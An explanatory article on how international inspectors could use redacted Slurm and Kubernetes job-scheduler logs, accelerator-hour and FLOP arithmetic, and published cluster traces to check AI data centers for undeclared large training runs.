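# Inspecting Redacted Job-Scheduler Logs in AI Data Centers

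## What scheduler logs are and why inspectors might want them

A scheduler log is a running record of which jobs were assigned which chips on a large computing cluster, and for how long. A cluster is a group of machines on a shared fast network that can split one task among them. The chips that do most of the arithmetic in an AI cluster are accelerators, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Accelerators are expensive and usually in short supply, so operators use a scheduler to queue requests and assign machines to each one. Slurm is one such program, and Kubernetes with a queueing add-on is another. The scheduler produces the log as a by-product, which operators use to bill customers and to find out why something crashed.

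Researchers have proposed that inspectors could also use these records. If states ever agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, inspectors will need to check what a data center's chips have been doing, and the scheduler already records much of that. The records also contain information that the data center's owner would rather not share. The invented record below contains both kinds of information. It describes one job, which is a unit of work that someone submits to the scheduler.

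| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 730218 |
| User and account | m.lindqvist, Pellworth Robotics |
| Job name | base-model-3-pretrain |
| Accelerators | 16,384, on 2,048 machines |
| Start | 3 March, 08:00 |
| End | 26 April, 08:00 |
| Outcome | Completed |

Lindqvist, an engineer at one of the data center's customers, asked for 16,384 accelerators and had them for 54 days. That reservation is the job's allocation, and it includes any time the accelerators sat idle. If the software crashed at midnight and nobody restarted it until morning, the accelerators still belonged to the allocation. One accelerator allocated for one hour is one accelerator-hour.

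In the invented record, one job corresponds to one training run, but real logs are messier. A run of this length would almost certainly stop for hardware faults and restart, so it would appear as a string of shorter jobs. A single job can also hold many small experiments.

The job name suggests that Lindqvist was training a model. Training creates a model by feeding it batches of data and, after each batch, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates this initial stage from fine-tuning, which shapes the behaviour of an existing model, and from inference, the use of a model to do work such as answering questions. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it is a form of training. Without the job name, an inspector could not tell from the record which of these took place, because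 a company running a popular chatbot could hold the same number of accelerators for the same 54 days.

### The inspector's question

An inspector can learn little about how chips are used by counting them. Uppsala University (2026), comparing AI treaties with arms control, notes that sarin has no civilian use, while one GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is therefore nearly enough to establish a violation, but finding 16,384 GPUs establishes only that the site is a data center.

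The inspector needs to know what the chips did. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a deliberately demanding case, an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and may not carry it out unmonitored. At each site, the inspector must then determine whether a large training run took place that the host (the party whose data center is being inspected) did not declare, or that the agreement prohibits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes much the same task from the host's side, as proving that no undeclared work ran on the cluster. Verification can cover much more. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes safety testing and the results of capability evaluations among the claims to check, but a scheduler log provides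 little evidence about those.

The size of a run matters because it is a rough indicator of danger. Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a compute limit as one of their example policy goals. They doubt that size will remain a good indicator, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous run and because more of the danger will probably come from further work on existing models.

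*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways a host can break such an agreement. The host can misdescribe what its chips did, openly declare something that the rules forbid, run undeclared work on a cluster that inspectors know about, or hide a whole cluster. The paper calls the host the prover and the inspector the verifier. A scheduler log is most relevant to undeclared work on a known cluster. It doesn't help with a hidden cluster, which inspectors have to find by other means, such as tracking chip sales.

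Even at a known site, the host has to prove that it isn't hiding a run. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show it lacks one. Compute accounting partly solves this problem. A site has a known number of chips and a month has a known number of hours, so the more of the resulting accelerator-hours the host can explain, the smaller any hidden run must be.

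### The host's worry

A competitor could learn from the invented record that Pellworth Robotics is a customer, that it is training its third base model, roughly how much computing the model took, and when the run finished, which is a fair hint about a launch date. The competitor would also learn that Lindqvist is worth bribing. A few months of such records would reveal the host's whole business, and the machine names would help an attacker plan a break-in.

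Baker and colleagues regard declarations of how an organisation uses its chips as highly sensitive, because in their scheme these would include model weights (the trained parameters) and algorithms. They rate declarations of who owns the chips as less sensitive. A scheduler log falls somewhere between the two. It contains no weights and normally no training data, but the names and timing it records are still sensitive.

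Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant detail accompanies the relevant part, and how much a rival's intelligence services already know. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. Outsiders can't easily tell such a refusal from an attempt to hide a violation, so a host with legitimate secrets also has a reason to want an inspection it can tolerate.

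Arms control inspections usually protect secrets unrelated to compliance through managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits. A host might cover a machine, keep inspectors to one corridor, or hand over a document with some lines blacked out. Inspectors accept this as long as they can still determine whether the host is complying. In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency arranges managed access when a state requests it and protects the state's confidential information, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020). For a scheduler log, managed access would mostly mean redaction, which is removing, replacing or coarsening fields before an inspector sees them. The host might delete the job name and replace "Pellworth Robotics" with a pseudonym, a code that can stay the same from one record to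 the next.

How much a host may hide is partly a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

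Some advocates would open AI companies to inspectors without bargaining over secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies with read-only access to worklogs, code, messages and compute telemetry (measurements reported by the machines). It argues that rival states can already steal most of these secrets through insiders and hacking, so openness would give away little. That may be right about a leading lab, but it is much less convincing for a data center that rents chips to hundreds of outside customers, who have secrets of their own and no part in the agreement. Whole-lab inspection also requires both governments to give up secrets that they still spend money protecting. Redaction matters only for agreements that they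 would refuse to sign on those terms.

### From accelerator-hours to FLOP

Rules on training usually set their limits in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as a computer stores them. Accelerator-hours would make a poor unit for a limit, since an hour on a new chip can be worth many hours on an old one. The conversion takes one line:

FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × average utilisation

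The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak operations per second is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilisation is the average fraction of that speed the chips reach, and it is well below 1 because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

For the invented job, 16,384 accelerators for 54 days of 24 hours comes to 21.2 million accelerator-hours. Take a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to that of NVIDIA's H100 chip, and a utilisation of 40%:

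21.2 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Only the accelerator-hours in this calculation come from the log. To get the peak speed, the inspector has to know which chips the site holds and which number format the job used, since many accelerators run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The 40% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, ranging from 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% to 3.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

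An inspector who does not want to rely on the host's utilisation figure can assume 100%, which gives an upper bound on compute, here 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, this assumption can make a permitted job look like a violation. The 16,384 accelerators would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week at 100% utilisation but would need nearly 18 days at 40%, so a ten-day job running at 40% would wrongly appear to breach a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

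The same arithmetic is already part of European regulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate their training compute under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In the annex, the European Commission offers what it calls a hardware-based approach:

C = N × L × H × U

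Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. N times L is the number of accelerator-hours multiplied by 3,600, so the two formulas are equivalent. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. An inspector could do the same with a series of jobs. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the invented job is nearly fifty times larger.

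The invented job would also exceed the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model above 10²³ FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and one above 10²⁵ is presumed to carry systemic risk, which obliges its developer to notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which gives a range of 2.1 to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this job, all of it above the higher threshold.

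Unlike an inspector who has only a log, a developer filling in this formula can measure utilisation and knows what each job was for. Under the Commission's rules, a job's purpose affects whether its computing counts. If a developer uses one model to write private training data for another, that computing counts towards the new model's total, including the computing spent on samples the developer throws away. Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something does not count, and neither do model evaluations. Two jobs with the same allocation can therefore be treated differently. Telling training from inference would not be enough to separate them, because writing the training data is itself inference.

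The guidelines also allow training compute to be estimated from the model's design. For large language models of the common "dense" type, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (the fragments of text that the model learns from). This method avoids the problem of utilisation, but unlike the hardware-based formula, it requires parameter and token counts, which are among the model details that a host wants to keep hidden.

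### Two requirements for a redacted log

A redacted log is useful to an inspector only if the records behind it are complete and true. Baker and colleagues ask that declarations in general be "correct and complete". For a scheduler log, this means that every job on the site's accelerators appears in it and that each entry matches what the chips did. The host produces the log on its own machines, with software it can alter, so even a log with no visible errors is weak evidence on its own.

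The redaction must also leave the relevant facts visible. If the host reports every allocation only as "more than 1,000 accelerators" and every duration only as "more than a week", the log is still accurate, but the inspector can no longer tell a job of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP from one of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, replacing a customer's name with a code prevents an inspector from asking the customer whether it really rented the chips, so the inspector can't tell an invented customer from a real one.

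The published proposals give inspectors little help with either requirement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists chip activity logs among seven things that inspectors could examine at a data center. The logs would let them check that the host used its chips for the declared purposes and within agreed limits, and that only licensed code ran. The list does not specify what fields the logs should have or how long the host should keep them. The paper's table of evasion techniques includes "doctoring logs" but gives no remedy for it. The paper does suggest that inspectors might get limited access, enough to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see exactly what the chips were working on.

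Those logs would also come from the chips, and according to the paper, an agreement would probably have to require chips with this function. Scheduler logs already exist, but they are one layer up, in the host's own software, where the host can rewrite them more easily.

Other proposals involve similar records but don't describe the scheduler. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators keep a registry of what their chips do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cloud providers' metadata and billing records first among its monitoring mechanisms. Daley imagines a jointly run secretariat that compares tamper-evident records of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access when something looks wrong. The closest proposal, in AI Frontiers, points out that AI companies constantly save logs of the jobs their staff submit, and would give inspectors those logs unredacted.

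## Deciding which records to request

Inspectors can only obtain records that the host keeps, and schedulers differ widely in what they keep. Slurm can store a row for every job indefinitely, while a Kubernetes cluster on default settings deletes its event records after an hour. Before the inspected period begins, an agreement therefore has to specify what the host will record and keep, because records requested on the day of the visit may have been deleted months earlier.

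### One job's path through Slurm

Slurm has a controller on a management machine and a daemon (a background program) on each machine that does the computing, called a node. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, explains how these parts work together. Lindqvist's invented job 730218 can serve as the example.

Lindqvist writes a script that specifies how many accelerators the job needs and which program to start, then submits it with the `sbatch` command. The controller assigns the job number, records the time and puts the job in a queue. When 2,048 suitable machines are free, the controller reserves them and their daemons start the program. The script can launch several pieces of work inside the same allocation, one after another or at the same time, and Slurm records each as a job step.

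The controller then reports the job to an accounting database. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, the records usually pass through a separate database daemon, which stores them in a MySQL or MariaDB database. If that daemon stops responding, the controller queues the records and delivers them later. In a long outage, the queue fills up and the controller starts to drop records. A gap in the job records can therefore have an innocent cause, and the daemon's logs for the same hours should show whether an outage caused it.

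Operators read the database with a command named sacct. An inspector who asks only for "the sacct output" may get very little, because the default settings suit an engineer checking a recent job. The report starts at midnight of the current day, covers one cluster, and shows ordinary users only their own jobs. If Slurm has restarted a job under the same number, only the latest attempt appears. The request has to specify all users, all clusters, every attempt and exact dates. It should also ask the operator to use the option that cuts each job's times to those dates, so that a job running since February adds only its March hours to the March total.

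SchedMD's *sacct* manual defines more than a hundred fields. These matter most for an inspection:

| Field | Use to an inspector | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | Identifies the job; missing numbers prompt questions | How many jobs the site runs |
| SLUID, Restarts | Separate repeated attempts at one job | How often jobs fail |
| User, Account | Show which jobs belong together | Names of staff and customers |
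| JobName | Hints at the purpose, though users can type anything | Names of projects and products |
| ReqTRES | Resources the user asked for | Size of planned work |
| AllocTRES | Resources Slurm reserved, the basis for accelerator-hours | Size of actual work |
| NodeList | Links the job to particular machines | Layout of the cluster |
| Submit, Start, End | Give the waiting time and the duration | Timing of a product |
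| State | Shows whether the job finished, failed or is still running | Technical trouble |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir | Help to connect jobs from the same project | File paths, model settings, sometimes passwords |

Most fields belong in both columns. JobName and SubmitLine are the easiest to leave out, because an inspector can calculate accelerator-hours without them and users choose their contents. NodeList is harder to leave out because, without some code for each machine, nobody can check whether two jobs claimed the same accelerators at the same time.

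Whether these fields contain anything depends on how the operator set up the cluster. Slurm keeps no accounting records until the operator configures a place to store them, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for the main settings file. Even then, the resources it tracks by default include processors, memory and nodes but not GPUs, so a site could have years of job records that list no GPUs. An inspector could still work out each job's GPU count from the node list and an inventory if every job took whole machines, but not if jobs shared them.

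When Slurm keeps job records, it keeps them indefinitely by default. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* gives the same default for node events (such as a machine going down), advance reservations, and transactions, which are the changes administrators make to accounts and limits. Operators of busy clusters often set a retention limit because a large database becomes hard to manage. Archiving is a separate setting and is off by default, so purged records are lost unless the operator has turned it on.

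Slurm can also store each job's script and environment variables (settings passed to the program), but only if the operator switches this on. Both contain many secrets. Since version 26.05, an operator can delete them and keep the job records, as Ole explained to other administrators on SchedMD's mailing list (*Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*). An inspector who finds no scripts should therefore not assume that someone has destroyed evidence.

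### Requested, allocated and used

TRES in the field names above is short for "trackable resources", Slurm's term for anything it counts. ReqTRES lists the minimum the user requested, and AllocTRES lists what Slurm reserved. The two can differ, for example when a user asks for four accelerators and sole use of a machine that has eight. Slurm then allocates all eight, and an inspector should count eight, since nobody else could use the other four.

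A third group of fields, TRESUsage, records what the job did with its allocation, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of computing. First, the usual utilisation reading on NVIDIA's chips is the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip can show 95% on this reading while running at 40% of its peak speed, so that percentage cannot be used for utilisation in the FLOP formula. Second, sacct prints 0 for some measurements the system never gathered, so a row of zeros could mean either an idle job or a missing sensor.

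Allocated accelerator-hours are cruder than the usage fields, but they set a ceiling on how much computing a job could have done. As long as the scheduler's restrictions work, a job cannot run on chips it was not allocated. The usage fields are more useful later, for comparison with independent measurements.

### The same job on Kubernetes with Kueue

Kubernetes runs software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. It assigns work to machines in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on one machine. By itself, Kubernetes tries to place pods as soon as they arrive, which suits websites better than large training jobs. Kueue, the queueing add-on, holds a job back until there is room for all of it.

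Lindqvist would send a description of the job to the API server, the program that handles every request to the cluster. Kueue then creates a Workload object, a record of how many pods the job needs and what resources each requires. When the job's queue has enough unused quota, Kueue reserves it and marks the Workload as admitted. Kubernetes then creates the pods, its scheduler picks a machine for each, and an agent on that machine starts the pod's containers.

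Admission is a decision about quota, so it does not prove that any pod ran. Kueue may admit a job whose pods then wait for an hour because a machine has failed. To calculate allocated accelerator-hours, the inspector needs pod records that show how many accelerators each pod held, on which machine, and between what times.

| Record | What it shows | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| Workload object | Queue, resources requested, time of admission | Usually until someone deletes the job |
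| Pod | Machine, accelerators, times, container image, command | Until someone deletes the job, or until more than 12,500 finished pods build up |
| Event | Placement, failures, evictions | One hour |
| Audit log | Who asked the API server to do what, and when | None, because logging is off until the operator supplies a policy |

Kubernetes has no built-in counterpart to Slurm's accounting database. It stores the cluster's current state, and operators delete old objects as they clean up. Seven attempts at a job with one pod on each of 2,048 machines would exceed the limit of 12,500 finished pods.

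That leaves the audit log, which has four levels. "None" records nothing. "Metadata" records who made a request, when, and which object it concerned. "Request" adds the content of the request, and "RequestResponse" also adds the reply. Metadata records too little for this purpose, although a host with secrets would naturally prefer it. It would show that the scheduler had assigned a certain pod, but not the machine or the number of accelerators, because both are in the content. The Request level includes those facts, along with the command and any environment variables written into the pod's description.

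Neither level fits well. It would be better to run a small program that watches the cluster and copies a few fields from each pod to permanent storage: a code for the owner, the accelerators, the machine, and the start and end times. Many operators already run something like this for billing. The resulting records would be roughly equivalent to those in Slurm's database, but the host would have to install the program before the inspected period, and the inspector would have to examine one more piece of software.

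### What cloud providers and large companies already record

Companies that rent out accelerators routinely keep such records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) examined what these companies collect, using public privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers already had billing data showing the hardware each customer requested and the hours of use. They also collected power consumption and network traffic between machines to keep the service running well. Only some collected readings from inside each machine, such as how busy the accelerators were. By design, providers generally could not see customers' code, training data or model settings.

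Billing records are worth requesting because a host that alters its scheduler log would have to alter its invoices to match, and customers hold copies of the invoices. Heim and colleagues rated billing data as very hard or impossible to falsify, but they were considering a customer who tries to deceive a provider. In an international inspection, the provider may be the host, which writes the bills and could falsify them.

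The interviews are nearly three years old. The finding on billing almost certainly still holds, since providers still charge for accelerator time. It is less certain how many providers keep readings from inside the machines, or for how long. The tools are easy to get, since Slurm can now track GPU utilisation and GPU memory for each job, but providers may not keep the results. If inspectors will depend on these readings, an agreement should explicitly require them.

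The largest AI developers are a harder case because several schedule jobs with software that outsiders cannot examine. Google has long relied on an internal system, Borg, the forerunner of Kubernetes. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some specific tasks, including parts of training, while OpenAI uses a method based on Google's technology. OpenAI has said that it manages its training jobs through Kubernetes. One company may well run several schedulers, such as Slurm for training and Kubernetes for inference.

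In-house schedulers do produce records, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research based on theirs, as Heim and colleagues point out. But an inspector has no public manual that explains what each field means, and small differences in meaning matter. For example, the research institute Ai2 built its own scheduler, which it described in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026). Ai2 tracks availability, which is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work, separately from occupancy, which it measures as a fraction of the available time. A cluster with a tenth of its machines out of service could therefore show 100% occupancy. Ai2's scheduler also uses time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the same accelerators, so calculating a job's accelerator-hours from its first start and last end would overstate them.

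A request to such a company should therefore describe the information needed, without using Slurm's field names. The host should supply a dictionary that defines each field in its records.

### Computing that the job records miss

A scheduler records only the work it assigns. An engineer who can log in to a machine directly can start a program there without the scheduler. SchedMD warns that tasks launched over SSH, the standard tool for remote login, run outside Slurm's monitoring or control, and it strongly recommends an add-on that attaches such logins to a job the user already has on that machine. Machines the operator has removed from the scheduler entirely are a bigger problem, because the log may have no record of them.

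An inventory of every machine on the site, with a history of when each was out of service, would help the inspector find accelerator-hours that the logs don't account for. Suppose a site has 20,000 accelerators, which makes 14.4 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If logged jobs account for 13.1 million and repairs for 0.6 million, 0.7 million remain. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, those hours are enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The accelerators were probably idle. Power readings from those machines could support that explanation, but without the inventory the inspector would not know to request them.

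Some software does its own scheduling inside an allocation, commonly Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs across many machines. If a customer held 1,000 accelerators for a month and used Ray to run 40,000 tasks on them, Slurm might show a single job. The accelerator-hours would be correct, but the inspector could not tell one large training run from thousands of small experiments. Ray keeps its own record of the tasks, but often only while its cluster is running, so someone would have to export that record before shutting the cluster down.

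Schedulers can also be stacked by running Slurm inside a Kubernetes cluster, as Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky* (2026) describes. Kubernetes records then cover the containers that make up Slurm, while the jobs appear only in Slurm's accounting. Inspectors should request records from every layer that assigns accelerators but add up the hours from only one, or they will count the same chips twice.

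The inner layer often belongs to the customer. If Pellworth Robotics rents 2,048 whole machines and runs Slurm on them itself, the data center's only record may be the lease. The detailed log then belongs to Pellworth, and the host cannot hand it over unless the rental contract allows it. An agreement that relies on scheduler logs would have to require hosts to include that permission in their contracts, at least with large customers.

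Inference services raise a different difficulty because they have no natural end. In sacct, a chatbot that has been running since January is a job in the state "running" with an unknown end time, and that record doesn't change if the operator switches the accelerators from answering questions to training a model. On Kubernetes, the chatbot may never pass through Kueue. Hourly counts of the running copies would help, along with hourly totals of requests answered or data sent outside the site. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to exchange little data with outside networks, so a service that holds thousands of accelerators and sends out almost nothing would be worth asking about. The totals would also reveal how popular the chatbot is, which its owner may want to keep secret.

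Restarts split one training run across many records. Lindqvist's 54-day run might consist of nine six-day jobs, with each job after the first loading the checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) from the one before. Each job would use about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below 10²⁵, although the whole run uses about 3 × 10²⁵.

When Slurm restarts a job itself, it keeps the job number, raises the restart count and gives the new attempt its own identifier, the SLUID. If Lindqvist instead submits a new job by hand, Slurm assigns a new number and does not link the two. Stable pseudonyms for the user, account and working directory would let an inspector regroup many of these jobs. More directly, an agreement could require every job in a training run to carry the same code in the WCKey, Slurm's free-text field for grouping jobs. A dishonest customer could use two codes for one run, so the inspector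 would still need to check the codes against the size and timing of the jobs.

### Who controls Slurm, and whether a rival state should care

SchedMD now belongs to NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. When it announced the purchase in December 2025, NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. Some users doubt that this will last. Five people told Cherney and Nellis of fears that NVIDIA would subtly favour itself, for instance by writing updates for its own chips before those of rivals. Senator Elizabeth Warren called Slurm a chokepoint for government supercomputers in a letter to the US energy and defense secretaries, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She also noted that NVIDIA had not committed to releasing every future feature as open source. In October 2026 NVIDIA (2026) opened the code of Run:ai, another scheduling platform it had bought, which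 suggests that it is not closing its scheduling software for now.

These are mostly worries about competition. A Chinese host might worry instead that an American company writes the software whose records will be evidence against it. Slurm's licence largely addresses this, because Slurm is free software under the GNU General Public License. Anyone may read, change and redistribute the code, so a government that distrusts NVIDIA can maintain its own version. Documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng processors recommends Slurm 18.08.7, which belongs to a series from August 2018. Users who follow that advice do not depend on anything NVIDIA has released, but they would have poorer records, because a version that old has no SLUID.

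The freedom to modify Slurm is a bigger problem for the inspector than for the host, because a host can legally run a version that leaves certain jobs out of the accounting, whoever maintains the official one. Inspectors need to know which version the site runs and how the host has changed and configured it.

### A model request

The request below applies to sites using any scheduler. It covers a fixed period and gives all times in a single stated time zone, because sacct by default prints times without a time zone. Pseudonyms replace the names of people, customers and machines, and stay the same throughout the period.

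The host should keep any job names, scripts, command lines and environment variables it records, but not hand them over. If a question arises about a particular job, the two sides can discuss showing part of that job's record under supervision. Letting the host delete this material immediately would protect secrets slightly better but leave no way to settle such a question.

| Record | What the host hands over | Why the inspector needs it |
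|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Every attempt at every job, including those still running: owner, accelerators allocated by type, machines, submit, start and end times, final state, run label | To calculate accelerator-hours and regroup split runs |
| Inner schedulers | Start, end and accelerators for large tasks that Ray or a similar system ran inside an allocation | To see what a long allocation contained |
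| Services | Hourly number of running copies and total outside traffic for each large inference service | To notice when a service's accelerators may be doing something else |
| Node inventory | Every machine with accelerators on the site, its chip type and number, and the dates it arrived and left, whether or not a scheduler manages it | To know how many accelerator-hours existed |
| Maintenance | When each machine was down or withdrawn from use, and the reason | To explain hours without jobs |
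| Advance reservations | Machines set aside for a user or purpose, with dates, even if no job ran | To explain machines that other users could not get |
| Configuration | Scheduler versions and local changes to the code; settings for accounting, tracked resources, deletion and audit logging; the date of every change | To know what the scheduler was able to record, and when that changed |
| Record-keeping faults | Outages of the accounting database, with logs from the programs involved | To tell a technical gap from a deletion |
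| Field dictionary | The meaning and unit of every field supplied | To read records from in-house schedulers correctly |

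## Reading job sizes and durations for signs of large training runs

An inspector with the job records would look first for large allocations that lasted for weeks. Published traces, which are copies of clusters' logs with the names removed, give some idea of how well this would work. Companies have released them mainly to help researchers design better schedulers.

### What real logs look like

The oldest trace still in common use comes from Philly, a Microsoft service for training models. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) found that only about 0.5% of Philly's jobs ran for more than a week. Jobs on more GPUs tended to run longer, so the larger jobs created most of the demand. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used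 records from Slurm's sacct command to study Helios, a data center of the Chinese company SenseTime. In each of Helios's four clusters, more than half of the GPU jobs used a single GPU, but these jobs used only 3% to 12% of the GPU time (accelerator-hours).

Language models made the imbalance steeper. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center. In Acme's Kalos cluster, pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model) made up 3.2% of the jobs and 94.0% of the GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs and 0.8% of the GPU time. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found a more even mix on two Meta clusters that served many kinds of research.

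| Trace | Period | Jobs | GPUs | Share of GPU time taken by large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | 75 days, October to December 2017 | 96,260 | 2,490 | More than half, with no exact figure |
| Helios (SenseTime) | April to September 2020 | 3.36 million, of which 1.58 million used GPUs | 6,416 | About 60% for jobs on 8 or more GPUs, which were under 10% of GPU jobs |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March to August 2023 | 1.09 million | 4,704 | Over 96% in Kalos for jobs on 256 or more GPUs |
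| Meta's research clusters | 11 months in 2023 and 2024 | 4 million | 24,000 | 66% and 52% for jobs on 256 or more GPUs |

All four are now out of date because AI clusters have grown enormously. The largest recent release is Alibaba's, from 2026. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) reports that it covers 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters over 185 days and labels each workload by type, such as training, online inference or development. Those labels would be very useful to an inspector, but in an inspection the host would assign them.

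A much smaller trace shows a single project from start to finish. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s on which one team adapted two existing language models, each with about 70 billion parameters, for medical use between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 3.3% of jobs ran on 17 or more eight-GPU machines, but they used 73.3% of the GPU time. Medium-sized jobs became more common from mid-February, as the team moved from further pretraining to fine-tuning. An outsider could have guessed the project's stages from the job sizes, although it helped that nobody else was using the cluster.

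*BootSeer* (2025) reports more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a single busy production cluster. The jobs requested over 700,000 GPUs in total, an average of about 25 per job, counting each GPU once for every job that used it.

The imbalance saves an inspector a lot of reading. At Kalos, the jobs on 256 or more GPUs would account for nearly everything the cluster did. At Meta, the smaller jobs matter more, because a third of its 150 million A100-hours is 50 million, enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

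On the same assumptions, the 4 million Meta jobs total about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The older traces are therefore very unlikely to contain a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. They are good evidence of what ordinary AI work looks like, but they include no example of the kind of run an inspector enforcing such a limit would look for.

### Misleading records

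Inspectors should also examine jobs that did not finish, because engineers often set a generous limit on a training run and stop it when the model no longer improves. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time. Among Helios jobs on 64 or more GPUs, users cancelled roughly 70%, and fewer than a quarter completed.

A job's duration often reflects the cluster's rules more than the work. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses 75,703 jobs from one month on Perlmutter, an American scientific supercomputer. None lasted longer than 48 hours, because the queue rules don't allow it. Meta's clusters had a limit of seven days, so Lindqvist's invented 54-day run would have needed at least eight jobs there. Philly's records instead make some jobs look longer than they were, because they count automatic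 retries as part of the original job. The longest "job" took about 60 days over three attempts, of which the successful one took about 25 days.

Hardware faults would split a large run into many much smaller attempts. Kokolis and colleagues project that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours on average. At that rate, Lindqvist's run would fail about 720 times, and each attempt would average only 4 × 10²² FLOP. Newer hardware and training software may do better than Meta's A100 clusters did, but an inspector should still expect to join many attempts into one run, some of them with different job numbers.

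Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in behaviour. Li could match only 47% of the execution periods in Alibaba's trace to a record of how long the work had waited. The matched share jumped near day 108, and the scheduler's behaviour appeared to change at the same time. Li attributes this apparent change to the records and discards the earlier data for that analysis. An inspector who saw such a jump should check the host's configuration history before suspecting anything.

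A job's purpose is the hardest thing to read from a log. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to study inference across a whole cluster using its Slurm database. Only 903 of 500,000 jobs could be identified as running inference software such as vLLM. The researchers did not open the job scripts, to protect users' privacy, and an inspector with redacted records would not see them either. Classifiers that use power and other telemetry might help, but they need data that schedulers don't normally keep.

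### Flagging a single workload

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find large training runs without knowing what each job was for. "Compute structuring" means arranging computing work to avoid regulation, for example by splitting a training run into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold. The term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking up a large payment so that no part has to be reported.

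These calculations were designed for cloud providers that watch their customers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, and that these providers know who their customers are, measure every workload and share reports on large ones. They also assume that a customer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer would be out of date. An inspector, however, would have to run the same calculations on records from a host that might be helping the customer.

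The first algorithm looks at one workload at a time:

1. Identify the customer and read what the customer declared. If the declaration is "training", accept it and stop.
2. Otherwise, find three quantities: the most operations the workload could have performed, its operations per second, and the rate at which its machines exchanged data.
3. If all three reach their thresholds, label the workload "training".
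4. If only one or two do, label it "potentially training".
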